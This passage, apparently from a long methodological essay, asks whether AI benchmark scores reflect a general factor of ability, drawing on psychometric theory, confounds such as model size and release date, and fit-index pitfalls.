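Many other networks produce correlations that a single factor cannot. Suppose the tests form a chain, with links only from A to B, B to C and C to D, and each neighbouring pair correlates at 0.7. Then A and C correlate at 0.49, and A and D at 0.34. A's squared loading is 0.49 when calculated from the correlations among A, B and C, but 0.24 when calculated from those among A, C and D, so no single factor fits all four tests. Fit can therefore rule out particular models, but whenever a factor model of normally distributed scores fits well, some network fits equally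 well.

The same problem arises with Thomson's sampling theory. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) revived it in a modern form. *Measuring mental capacity* (Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, 2013) then concluded that Thomson's model is statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, although the two imply very different things about how the brain works. Researchers need other evidence to choose between them, such as evidence about how abilities develop. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) calls for models of the mechanisms of thinking that also explain differences between people.

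### Shalizi's criticism and the replies

The statistician Cosma Shalizi made the best-known modern case against general intelligence as a cause. His *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) starts with a theorem about tables of positive numbers. It implies that if all the correlations between tests are positive, the first principal component must have a positive weight on every test. Researchers who already know that the correlations are all positive therefore learn nothing new from the positive weights.

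The theorem doesn't guarantee that the factor will be large, but large factors are easy to get. Shalizi filled 1,000 correlation tables for five imaginary tests with random positive numbers, and a single factor accounted for an average of 47 per cent of the variance. A one-factor model can still fit such data very badly, and a significance test decisively rejected it for his first random table.

Good fit doesn't establish a single cause either. Shalizi simulated 1,000 people with 2,766 independent abilities and 11 tests, with each test score adding up between 232 and 882 of those abilities. One factor accounted for 48 per cent of the variance, and the one-factor model easily passed the significance test (p = 0.71). That share was higher than the average of 29 per cent over 1,000 repetitions. He argues that factor analysis, like a stopped clock, may give the right answer but provides no evidence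 that the answer is right.

Shalizi concedes that real intelligence tests fail the one-factor test that his simulated tests, built on the sampling model, pass. Ilić and Gignac's one-factor model also fitted AI benchmark scores badly, which counts against random sampling from a single pool as much as against a single ability. Both theories need additions, such as sub-pools or group factors, to describe real scores.

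One reply is that the general factor is very stable across sets of tests. Shalizi says a different set of tests would give a different factor, and that the two would agree only by luck. But Krakauer cites 2004 research in which the general factors of separately built human test batteries correlated above 0.95. This is strong evidence that the factor isn't an accident of one battery, but it doesn't count against Thomson, because two batteries that sample the same pool would both have the pool's total as their factor. Shalizi could also answer that psychologists keep new tests only if they correlate with the old ones, which makes some of the agreement circular. People's relative positions are also fairly stable over time. An article in The Psychologist reports that about half the variance in measured intelligence persists from age 11 to about 80. A single ability could explain this, but so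 could many separate abilities that each persist.

Defenders also point out that the general factor predicts education, job performance and health. Shalizi grants that it has some predictive value, but replies that a combined score for intelligence, physical fitness and good looks would probably predict success in life even better, and no one would take that score for a single cause. He seems right that predictive value doesn't establish a single cause, but the predictions do show that the factor reflects more than skill at taking tests.

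A third reply is that a general factor can describe people's mental test results well without causing them. In *Factors of mental and physical abilities*, dynomight (2021) compares mental tests with physical ones, such as grip strength and pull-ups, which also tend to correlate positively. We can reasonably call some people fitter than others without believing that one number inside the body determines their performance. Shalizi has little reason to disagree, because he recommends factor analysis for summarising data and objects only to the causal conclusion.

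### Real properties and useful summaries

The third reply is instrumentalist, meaning that it treats a factor as a tool for describing and predicting scores. Realists, by contrast, think that a successful factor refers to a property of people or AI models that helps produce their scores.

Realists can argue that a common cause is a simple explanation of why scores on many different tests correlate. The statistician David Bartholomew, whom van der Maas and colleagues quote, thought that positive correlations were prima facie evidence of one, though he accepted that another mechanism might be responsible. A realist also has a reason to expect the pattern to continue in tests that no one has run yet. An instrumentalist can only extrapolate from past success, but doesn't have to defend a common cause when other mechanisms could produce the same correlations.

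In a 1950 passage that Tredoux quotes, Thomson wrote that the dispute would disappear if everyone regarded factors as statistics, perhaps no more real than an average or a cost-of-living index. He added that Spearman's factor might still be real in the sense of being useful and influential in people's lives. He dropped the passage from the next edition.

In a comment on dynomight's post, a reader called tailcalled takes an intermediate position, comparing general intelligence to temperature. Sunlight, friction and chemical reactions can all warm an object, but what happens next depends on its temperature, not on the source of the heat. Similarly, many different influences could add up to one general ability if each improved performance on all tests in the same proportions. Thomson's elements don't meet this condition, because each affects only some of the tests. Experiments would have to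 determine whether the influences on AI models meet it, so the choice between realism and instrumentalism is partly empirical.

### What the rival theories predict for language models

Krakauer applies the dispute to language models by contrasting shared training text with a shared mechanism (the transformer architecture and training to predict the next word). Shared text can explain why some models score higher than others only if the models differ in how much of it they saw or absorbed.

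To decide between the two, Krakauer removed the first principal component from the scores and checked whether the same benchmarks still correlated in successive periods. After the removal, competition mathematics and graduate-level science correlated at 0.92 in models from March 2023 to March 2024, but at only 0.13 in models from the following six months. School mathematics and graduate-level science had a stable negative correlation, at −0.74 and then −0.77. Krakauer concludes that the broad division between reasoning and routine execution is mechanistic, while the finer groupings depend on which models are in the sample.

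This is weak evidence, because neither period has more than eight models and stable training text could produce stable groups too. The negative correlations are also partly due to arithmetic. As Thomson pointed out, the average correlation among n tests can't be lower than −1/(n − 1), which is −0.25 for five tests. Krakauer's component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so once Krakauer removes it, what remains of each model's scores adds up to nearly zero. That alone pushes the average correlation close to −0.25, and across all the models Krakauer found −0.24.

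The theories do make different predictions that researchers could test:

| Theory | Source of the correlations | Prediction for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Single ability | One property affects every score | Benchmarks correlate even if they share no narrow skills or training text |
| Sampling | Benchmarks use overlapping sets of separate skills | Broad benchmarks have higher loadings; benchmarks with no skills in common don't correlate |
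| Shared training text | The same text helps with several benchmarks | Correlations are weaker for material that the training text doesn't cover |
| Mutualism | Learning one skill helps a model learn others | Correlations are weak early in training and grow |
| Process overlap | A few processes limit performance on many benchmarks | Correlations are higher among weak models than among strong ones |

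Mutualism's prediction is easier to test on language models than on children, because developers can save copies of a model throughout training and test each one.

Some existing results fit one of these predictions, but none is decisive. In Krakauer's data, the first component's share of the variance on four benchmarks fell from 92 per cent among earlier models to 80 per cent among later, stronger ones, as process overlap theory predicts. It would also fall if the later models were closer to one another in strength, or if many of them scored near the maximum. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models visual puzzles, and the scores hardly correlated with those on standard benchmarks, as sampling predicts for tests that share few skills. Shared training text would explain this result equally well if few documents contain such puzzles.

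## How much of the general factor is model size or release date?

Suppose a researcher pools benchmark scores from two generations of AI models, with the same number of models in each. On every benchmark, the newer generation's average is four within-generation standard deviations higher. Within each generation, scores on different benchmarks are uncorrelated, so a model that is good at mathematics for its generation is no more likely to be good at coding. In the pooled data, every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.8.

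If the standard deviation within a generation is one unit, the averages of the two generations lie two units above and below the overall average. This adds 2² = 4 to the variance of each benchmark, bringing it to 5. A model's generation shifts its scores on all benchmarks by the same amount, so the covariance between any two benchmarks is 4 and their correlation is 4/5. If the generations were two standard deviations apart instead of four, the correlation would be 0.5, and if they were one apart, it would be 0.2.

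With four benchmarks, the first principal component explains 85 per cent of the variance, and a one-factor model fits perfectly with four loadings of 0.89. Yet the factor reflects only which generation a model belongs to. If the newer generation scored higher because it had more general ability, models of the same generation would probably differ in that ability too, at least a little, and their scores would correlate within each generation.

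### What adjustment does

Researchers can check for a known common cause by holding it fixed. If z is the common cause, the partial correlation between benchmarks x and y is

r adjusted = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

In the two-generation example, each benchmark correlates with the generation at √0.8, so the numerator is 0.8 − 0.8 and nothing remains.

Suppose that in the four-benchmark example, model size, measured as the logarithm of the parameter count (the number of adjustable values in the model), correlates with the factor at 0.7 and affects the benchmarks only through it. Size then accounts for 49 per cent of the factor's variance. After adjusting for size, the correlation between mathematics and coding falls from 0.72 to 0.57, and the factor's share of the total variance falls from 57.5 to 43 per cent. The share falls by only about 15 points, although size accounts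 for about half of the factor's variance, because the adjustment also reduces the total variance. Studies often report only this drop, which makes the covariate look less important than it is.

### Parameter count

Kearns made the most detailed attempt to separate size from ability. His 4,395 models come from a public leaderboard and range from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. The 19 multiple-choice tasks all come from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, and cover things like logical deduction, sarcasm and counting objects.

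Kearns first predicted scores on each task from model size alone, using the S-shaped curve of item response theory with the logarithm of the parameter count in place of ability and a minimum score for guessing. Size explained between 12 per cent of the variance (on a logic task called Web of lies) and 52 per cent (on a wordplay task called Ruin names). He then correlated what the curves left unexplained. The mean correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs became slightly negative. The largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34. Most of the positive manifold therefore remained after adjusting for size.

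Kearns next fitted a factor model with five factors, the number that parallel analysis suggested for the raw scores. One factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance that the five factors explained together (the communal variance). Model size explained 47 per cent of the variation between models on this factor, and Kearns concludes that the factor is a proxy for scale. He suspects the same of the general factor that Ilić and Gignac found, although he reports that size explained only 25 per cent of the variation on that factor.

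His alternative, the structured capabilities model, makes two changes. It lets size influence the factors,

f = w log n + u

where n is the parameter count, w holds the effect of size on each factor and u is whatever size doesn't explain. It also transforms the scores so that they can follow an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. Kearns fitted the model with each change alone and with both:

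| Scores | Size included | RMSEA (lower is better) | Largest factors' shares of communal variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 0.088 | 72% and 16% |
| Raw | Yes | 0.089 | – |
| Transformed | No | 0.062 | 41%, 37% and 14% |
| Transformed | Yes | 0.068 | 41%, 36% and 14% |

Kearns says that including size shows the dominant factor is "illusory", but the transformation had already broken up the factor in the third row, where the model includes no information about size. On a task with two answer options, the transformation makes a rise from 51 to 52 per cent correct count about nine times as much as a rise from 75 to 76, so it isn't surprising that the factors change.

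Model size also explains 38, 55 and 42 per cent of the variance in the three new factors. If a correlation with size makes the old factor a proxy for size, it should make the second new factor one too. Because all three rise with size, they are likely to correlate with one another, probably at around 0.4 to 0.5 from this alone, so there could be a general factor above them.

Including size made the fit slightly worse by CFI and RMSEA, but improved the BIC and a similar measure, the AIC. With transformed scores, the AIC fell from 222,038 to 218,743. This improvement is weak evidence about the structure of abilities, because only one of the two statistical models uses data on each AI system's size. In a sample of 4,395, any predictor that explains half the variance of a single variable lowers the AIC by about 3,000.

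Kearns also tested whether his factors predict new tasks better than Ruan and colleagues' observational scaling laws, which use principal components. He left out one task at a time and estimated the factors from the other 18. He then used the lowest-scoring 80 per cent of models to learn how the factors relate to the missing task, and predicted the scores of the top 20 per cent. The average squared error was 1.156 for his structured model, 1.473 for principal components and 3.561 for size alone. The structured model did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but its advantage over principal components was not statistically significant (p = 0.637).

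That p-value treats the two sets of errors as if they came from different tasks. Pairing them task by task gives about 0.18, which is still not significant. One task, Temporal sequences, accounts for 70 per cent of the difference. Without it, the errors are 0.89 and 0.99. Even a clear win for one method would have been hard to attribute to its treatment of size, because the principal components came from raw scores and the factors from transformed ones.

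### Release date

Companies rarely publish the sizes of their best models, so studies of those models often can't adjust for size, and relying on estimates is risky. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests literary and linguistic analysis, compares 17 models, three of them with estimated sizes. Across all 17, larger models tended to give fewer answers that earned no credit (rank correlation −0.69). Among the 14 models with published sizes, no correlation between size and answer quality was significant.

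Release dates are public. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, but had parameter counts for only 13 of them. For the 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed the deviations from it. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent, all ten correlations stayed positive, and parallel analysis still kept the component. (In Zhu's larger sample, a similar adjustment lowered the first factor's share of common variance from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent.)

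Krakauer describes the 13-point difference as "temporal inflation". As in the four-benchmark example, the drop understates the role of release date, because the 77 per cent is a share of the much smaller variance that remained after removing date. Release date explained between 47 per cent of the variance (school mathematics) and 72 per cent (graduate-level science). If the average was about 60 per cent, date explains roughly two-thirds of the variance in the first component.

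Still, the deviations correlated at 0.71 on average, so models that scored above the trend for their release date on one benchmark tended to do so on the others. This is good evidence that a linear trend isn't the whole explanation. It is weaker evidence about size, since a large and a small model may come out on the same day.

Krakauer also analysed four periods separately, using four benchmarks:

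| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer reads these figures as the "rise and fall" of the general factor, which rose while companies were all building larger versions of the same design and fell when they began to specialise in reasoning, coding or tool use.

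The first and last rows support almost no conclusions. If scores on the four benchmarks were completely unrelated, the first component would still explain about 72 per cent of the variance on average with three models, and about 60 per cent with four. The observed 79 and 64 per cent are barely higher.

The remaining fall, from 92 to 80 per cent between the two middle periods, is very uncertain, though both figures are well above chance. The mean correlation was 0.90 among eight models in the earlier period and 0.73 among seven in the later one. For a single pair of benchmarks, a difference of that size would be smaller than its standard error. Averaging six pairs reduces the error only a little, because the pairs share the same few models.

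On five benchmarks, with seven models in each period, the share fell from 92 to 77 per cent. Krakauer argues that this decline must be "real architectural divergence", because models released within about six months of each other show hardly any time trend. But the earlier period lasted 13 months, and scores on competition mathematics rose by 34 points a year across the whole sample. The earlier period therefore probably contains a considerable time trend, which would raise its share. Specialisation may well have weakened the general factor since 2024, but these data can't establish that.

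### Does size cause the ability or only the scores?

Whether to adjust for size depends on how size affects the scores. There are two simple possibilities:

```
Size works through an ability

                    ┌──> mathematics
                    ├──> coding
size ──> ability ───┤
                    ├──> science
                    └──> reading

Size raises each score separately

          ┌──> mathematics
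          ├──> coding
size ─────┤
          ├──> science
          └──> reading
```

In the first diagram, larger models score higher because they are more able, so adjusting for size removes real differences in the ability the researcher wants to measure. In the second diagram, a larger model might store more facts, which helps in science, and separately handle longer programs, which helps in coding. Both scores then rise with size without a shared ability, and a researcher who doesn't adjust for size will find a general factor that reflects only differences in size.

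Kearns's own model follows the first diagram, in which size affects the capabilities, so we should expect the general factor to correlate with size. He nonetheless presents that correlation as a reason to distrust the factor. Twelve-year-olds read better than six-year-olds, but a reading test that correlates with age can still measure reading. Adjusting for age shows which children read well for their age, which is a different question. Kearns also says that his data can't support causal conclusions.

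Researchers who adjust often do so for purposes other than studying general ability. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) examines whether a language model that does well on one unfamiliar dataset also does well on another. Models that do better on familiar data tend to do better on everything, so the study controls for performance on familiar data before correlating scores on the unfamiliar datasets. It calls the correlation this removes "trivial (and arguably uninteresting)", but that correlation would be the main finding for someone studying general ability.

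The two diagrams make some different predictions. If size is the only common cause and acts on each score separately, the correlations should vanish among models of equal size. In Kearns's data they fell only to 0.48. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) compares benchmarks written in a language with benchmarks translated into it. Many pairs remain strongly correlated after adjusting for parameter count and a reading test, though one pair, which involves a test of facts about Sweden, does not.

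However, parameter count is an imperfect measure of scale, because two models with the same number of parameters may have trained on very different amounts of text. Suppose true scale produces all of a 0.64 correlation between two tasks, and parameter count captures half the variance in true scale. Adjusting for parameter count would lower the correlation to 0.47, almost exactly what Kearns found on average. His result rules out parameter count as the only common cause, but true scale could still be the only one.

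A second prediction is that if size acts only through one ability, its correlation with each benchmark must be proportional to that benchmark's loading. In the four-benchmark example, where size correlates with the factor at 0.7, it should correlate at 0.63 with mathematics, 0.56 with coding, 0.49 with science and 0.42 with reading. A correlation of 0.10 with reading would mean that size also affects the scores in some other way.

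Size doesn't affect all tests equally. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025), size explains 81 per cent of the variance in factual knowledge that models recall from training, but only about 50 per cent in linguistic competence. The slope for factual knowledge is also about twice as steep. These results would still be compatible with a single ability if factual knowledge had a loading about 1.3 times as high as that of linguistic competence, so a researcher needs the loadings as well as the correlations with size to decide whether there is a single ability.

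Kearns's fit statistics allow a rough version of this test, though he doesn't use them that way. His structured model has to reproduce 19 new correlations, between size and each task, with only five new numbers, the effects of size on the five factors. With transformed scores, the chi-squared measure of misfit rose from 1,547 to 2,127. Such a large increase for 14 additional constraints suggests that size affects some tasks directly rather than through the factors. In a sample this large, though, even small direct effects produce a large chi-squared, and the overall fit remained good. The most likely explanation combines the two diagrams, with most of the effect of size going through a few broad factors and the rest acting on tasks directly.

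### Training data as a common cause

A model's size and release date are easy to record, but its training data, which can also affect many scores at once, is much harder to find out. The simplest case is contamination, in which a benchmark's questions or answers appear in the training data. Companies also train their models on overlapping text and optimise them for well-known benchmarks. Krakauer describes this optimisation as a feedback loop that human testing lacks.

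One set of training tasks can be relevant to many benchmarks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checked 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test problems from 12 groups of benchmarks for copied passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. The benchmarks covered command-line work, customer service, school and competition mathematics, and ciphers. If such a check missed some overlap, one company's model could score higher on several apparently unrelated tests.

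A model can prepare for a benchmark without seeing leaked questions by practising the kind of task the benchmark contains. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied this effect in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, using 56 models, some of which finished training before November 2023 and some later. With the same amount of computation in the main stage of training, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After the researchers gave every model the same additional training on the task, old and new models followed the same scaling law.

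Some of the progress between release dates that a general factor reflects may therefore be better preparation for popular tests. If newer models have practised for all the benchmarks in a battery, the result will look like the two-generation example. However, the study covers only two benchmarks and compares models at equal computation. Newer models often use more computation, and equal practice wouldn't remove that advantage.

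Preparation can also make a general factor look too weak. Suppose that ability accounts for 60 per cent of the variance in every score, differences in preparation for 20 per cent, and unrelated noise for the rest. If every model had identical preparation, the scores would correlate at 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. If each company prepares for a different selection of benchmarks, so that preparation for one is unrelated to preparation for another, the correlation falls to 0.60. If each company prepares either equally for all the benchmarks or for none, it rises to 0.80.

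*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) provides evidence that benchmarks often rank models differently because the models are unevenly prepared for them. The study covered 61 models and 24 benchmarks, and every model received the same training for a benchmark before being tested on it. The rankings then agreed much better across all the benchmarks, and the score matrix became "essentially rank one", which means that one number per model and one per benchmark almost reproduce it. Shared contamination can hardly be the main source of the common factor in these data, since equal training strengthened the factor.

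Equal practice at the end of training doesn't remove all the earlier differences between models, though. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) argues that researchers must control for the base model to identify causal relations between capabilities. Models built on the same base model share its size and original training text, so the base model can raise or lower all their scores together.

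Comparing models within one family removes some of these differences, since members of a family usually have similar designs and training text. In *Train-before-Test*, rankings within a family also went from strong disagreement to nearly perfect agreement. But the members of a family differ mainly in size, so the single dimension that remains may be an ability that grows with size, or size may affect each benchmark score separately.

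## Can the scores themselves show that the latent model is wrong?

No table of scores can refute the bare claim that some latent variable explains its correlations. This follows from a theorem in *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?* (Suppes and Zanotti, 1981) about variables with two values, such as answers marked right or wrong. A variable that removes all dependence between the answers exists if and only if the answers have a joint probability distribution, which gives a probability for every combination of answers. If every AI model answers every question, the score matrix always provides such a distribution, because the share of models with each combination can serve as its probability.

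The proof shows how to build the variable. Four questions allow 16 patterns of right and wrong answers, and each AI model is assigned a number for its pattern. Models with the same number gave identical answers, so their answers to each question don't vary and can't correlate across questions. The number therefore satisfies local independence, but it merely relabels the data, and Suppes and Zanotti say that its "artificial character" severely limits its scientific interest. *Probabilistic Causality in Space and Time* (Suppes, 1988) states the theorem without the limit to two values.

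A latent model becomes testable once a researcher restricts the latent variable. *A Collection of Probabilistic Hidden Variable Theorems and Counterexamples* gives a simple case in which two observed variables must both respond to the latent variable in the same way. They then can't correlate negatively, so a negative correlation would refute the model.

The common factor model imposes three restrictions. There are fewer factors than tests, each score depends linearly on the factors, and the parts of the scores that the factors don't explain are uncorrelated. Without a limit on the number of factors, or if the unexplained parts could correlate freely, the model could reproduce any table of correlations. If scores could depend on a factor in any way, a number that just labels each pattern of scores would count as a factor. When a statistical test rejects the model, it rejects the three restrictions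 together and doesn't show which one is wrong.

Even with all three, a single-factor model ordinarily needs at least four tests before the data can contradict it. Suppes and Zanotti show that a third variable can completely explain a positive correlation between two normally distributed scores if it correlates with each at the square root of that correlation. Mathematics and coding correlate at 0.72, so the third variable would need to correlate with each at 0.85. Three tests have three correlations and three loadings, so there is usually an exact solution. Four tests have six correlations but only four loadings, so the model can fail to fit.

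### Spearman's tetrads

With one factor, each correlation is the product of two loadings, so multiplying the correlations of two separate pairs gives the product of all four loadings, however one pairs the benchmarks. In the running example, there are three ways to do so:

| Pairs | Product of correlations |
|---|---|
| Mathematics–coding and science–reading | 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.3024 |
| Mathematics–science and coding–reading | 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.3024 |
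| Mathematics–reading and coding–science | 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.3024 |

This is the tetrad test, which goes back to Spearman. Suppose the science and reading benchmarks share some questions, which raises their correlation from 0.42 to 0.60. The first product becomes 0.432 while the other two stay at 0.3024, so no single factor can produce the table.

The test detects the problem but doesn't show which part of the model is wrong. One explanation keeps the original loadings and adds 0.18 to the correlation between science and reading. Another gives the four benchmarks loadings of 0.75, 0.67, 0.84 and 0.72 and adds 0.22 to the correlation between mathematics and coding. Both reproduce all six correlations exactly. A researcher would have to look at the benchmark questions to choose between them.

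Passing the test doesn't prove that the factor exists either. Thomson's sampling model has no single cause, but it implies the same six correlations as the original example, so it passes the test exactly.

### Confirmatory factor analysis and its fit indices

Real correlations contain sampling error, so researchers need to know how large a departure from the model matters. They usually use confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher decides in advance which tests load on which factor and fixes all other loadings at zero. The software then finds the values of the remaining parameters that best reproduce the observed correlations. The differences between the observed and reproduced correlations are called residual correlations.

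Fitting a single factor to the altered table by maximum likelihood, the usual method, gives loadings of 0.87, 0.80, 0.74 and 0.65. The model predicts a correlation of 0.49 between science and reading, which leaves a residual of 0.11. The shared questions raised this correlation by 0.18, but the loadings shifted to fit part of the increase, and the model now overpredicts four other correlations. Residuals can therefore understate a fault and make pairs of tests that have no such fault look slightly wrong.

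A chi-squared test checks whether the residuals are larger than chance would produce, and here the single-factor model fails if the statistic exceeds 6.0. If the same correlations came from 50 AI models, the statistic would be 3.8 and the single-factor model would pass. It would fail with 100 AI models, where the statistic would be 7.6, and with 4,000, where it would be about 309. The result therefore depends on how many AI models the researcher tested as well as on how wrong the factor model is.

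Fit indices are meant to measure the size of the misfit. With 100 models, the altered table gives a CFI of 0.97, above the usual minimum of 0.95. The standardised root mean square residual (SRMR), roughly the typical size of a residual correlation, is 0.04, well below its usual limit of 0.08. But the RMSEA is 0.17, almost three times its limit of 0.06. The CFI is high because it compares the factor model with one that has no correlations between tests, and when tests correlate this strongly, almost any factor model looks good by comparison. The RMSEA is high because it divides the misfit by the number of ways the model could have failed, which is only two here.

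Hardy and colleagues point out that the traditional cut-offs come from simulations with 200 to 500 cases and fewer than 30 variables. A leaderboard with thousands of AI models is far outside that range.

Sometimes the analysis gives no usable answer. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) examines two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. With the first version, attempts to improve the fit often produced factor models that the software couldn't estimate. Raw scores from the second version gave an interpretable structure, but scores adjusted for guessing gave a different one that was harder to interpret. The study suggests that the cognition of language models may be hard for humans to interpret, or that the benchmarks have unclear aims. But the adjustment itself may explain the difference between the two structures. Subtracting a chance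 score and rescaling the rest would leave every correlation unchanged, so the adjustment probably included a nonlinear step, such as raising below-chance scores to zero.

Researchers look for the source of misfit with modification indices. Each index estimates how much the chi-squared statistic would fall if the model dropped one restriction, such as the restriction that the leftovers of two tests are uncorrelated. That index tests local independence for the pair. In the altered table, letting the leftovers of science and reading correlate would reduce the statistic to zero, but so would letting those of mathematics and coding correlate.

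Hardy and colleagues stress that a large index shows that a restriction is wrong but not why. Two questions may be near-copies, or some AI models may follow output formats better than others, which would make format-sensitive questions correlate with one another. It's risky to keep freeing pairs until the fit is acceptable, as Ilić and Gignac did with one of their three pairs, because the revisions are then chosen using the same data that should test them.

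### Why bifactor models fit so well

In a bifactor model, such as the one Ilić and Gignac chose, the general factor affects the tests directly. In the main alternative, a higher-order model, the general factor affects only the narrower group factors, which in turn affect the tests. For 12 tests in four groups of three, the higher-order model has 16 loadings and the full bifactor model has 24.

The higher-order model is the special case of the bifactor model where all tests in a group have the same ratio of general to group loading. The bifactor model therefore fits at least as well before any penalty for its extra loadings. Those loadings can also absorb small faults that have nothing to do with ability. For example, if two of the three tests in a group share an answer format, the group factor can absorb the extra correlation between them.

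*Are Fit Indices Used to Test Psychopathology Structure Biased?* (2019) used simulated data to study this problem in models of mental disorders. It concludes that choosing bifactor models by their fit may be misleading, and it questions the findings of earlier studies that did so. Kan, Psychogyiopoulos and colleagues list three rival explanations for the success of bifactor models in intelligence research. The bifactor structure may be roughly true, the fit indices may be biased towards it, or the data may come from a network of abilities.

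Clustered data are another possible cause. Strauss and Preacher show that a researcher who ignores clusters in the data, such as employees of the same organisation, is likely to find support for a bifactor model. The same could easily happen with language models. Suppose base models differ in overall strength, while the retrained versions of each differ only in particular groups of skills. A researcher who pools all the versions would find a general factor and several group factors, even though overall strength doesn't vary among versions of the same base model.

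### Comparing several abilities by several methods

Changing the tests can show that a model is wrong even when it fits the original scores well. The four multiple-choice tests in an earlier example correlated at 0.50, and no analysis of those four could separate knowledge from skill at guessing. Suppose a researcher adds tests of the same knowledge that require written answers, where skill at guessing doesn't help. If these also load on knowledge at 0.5, they correlate with the multiple-choice tests at only 0.25, and the drop from 0.50 shows the effect of the format.

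*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) turned this idea into a general design. A researcher measures several traits, using the same set of methods for each, and puts all the correlations in one table. In the paper's invented example, measurements of one trait by two different methods correlate at 0.57. Measurements of two different traits correlate at 0.51 when the method is the same, but at only 0.22 when the methods differ. The gap between 0.51 and 0.22 indicates how much the shared method contributes.

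The 0.57 correlation meets their first two requirements, because it is clearly above zero and higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods. The third is that it also exceeds the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. It does for the first method but not for the second, where different traits correlate at up to 0.68. The fourth is that the traits show the same pattern of correlations with one another whichever methods the researcher uses.

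Many real tests did much worse. In data from 1934, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. A factor analysis of the ratings alone would have found a strong common factor, most of which might have come from the act of rating.

The methods have to be as different as possible. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) includes a trait-by-method table that compares language models' answers on a new questionnaire with their answers on an established personality questionnaire. Two questionnaires are similar methods, so Campbell and Fiske would place agreement between them closer to reliability than to validity. The study also makes a more demanding comparison, between the models' self-reports and ratings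 of 2,500 responses to behavioural prompts. Its main criterion is human ratings of a sample of those responses, because AI judges also work with text and may share the tested models' biases.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied the approach on a much larger scale in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using 53 language models and 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each claims to measure (four capability concepts and seven safety concepts), because the benchmarks don't cover every combination of trait and method. They then asked whether benchmarks with the same label ranked the models more similarly than benchmarks with different labels did.

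Capability benchmarks with the same label often did not agree more closely with each other than with benchmarks under other labels. Benchmarks labelled "reasoning" and "knowledge", for instance, could agree with each other as closely as with benchmarks of their own kind. One general factor would produce this result. The choice of models may also contribute, because the open models range from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters, and differences that large raise or lower most capability scores together and can hide finer distinctions. Safety benchmarks with the same label often correlated only weakly, which suggests that benchmark designers use the same word for different things.

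In some cases, benchmarks with the same design, such as a multiple-choice format, correlated more strongly than benchmarks of the same concept. The "contextual harm" factor of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rests on the only two benchmarks in their set scored by text matching, so this result makes it more plausible that the factor reflects the scoring method. Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ, the test of social bias, agreed better with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, as three earlier studies had suggested. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for new commercial models, so mislabelling it as a measure of bias has practical consequences.

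Researchers have since tried to separate traits from methods by fitting models with a factor for each trait and each method. According to *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, these models often fail to converge, and researchers disagree on how best to specify them. The original comparison of correlations avoids these problems.

### Six structures for one leaderboard

Hardy and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to test rival structures on AI benchmarks. They used more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and the over 20,000 individual questions in its six benchmarks. There were too many questions to analyse at once, so they drew 400 random samples, each with a few questions from every benchmark, and fitted six structures to each sample.

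As a control, they also shuffled the benchmark labels, so that each "benchmark" became a random mixture of questions. If a structure fits almost as well after shuffling, its good fit comes mostly from its flexibility and is little evidence about the benchmarks. They also checked how well each structure predicted answers left out of the estimation, using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

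| Structure | RMSEA | CFI | CFI after shuffling | Held-out AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unrelated factor per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.76 | – | 0.90 |
| Higher-order | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| One factor per benchmark, correlated | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

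These are the corrected RMSEA values. Hardy and colleagues state that those in an earlier version of the paper resulted from a transcription error.

The fit indices count most clearly against the structure with unrelated factors, which allows no connection between benchmarks. The results for the other structures are less clear. Five of the six structures pass the usual RMSEA limit, but none comes near a CFI of 0.95, and all have an SRMR above 0.08. In the altered four-benchmark table, the CFI was good and the RMSEA bad, so the indices can conflict in either direction.

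Hardy and colleagues prefer the plain bifactor model as a balance of fit, prediction and simplicity. The results with shuffled labels weaken the case for it. Even when shuffling makes the groups of questions meaningless, the bifactor model has a CFI of 0.80, about the same as the higher-order model with the real groups. Its CFI advantage over a single general factor shrinks from 0.08 to 0.04, and its RMSEA advantage almost disappears.

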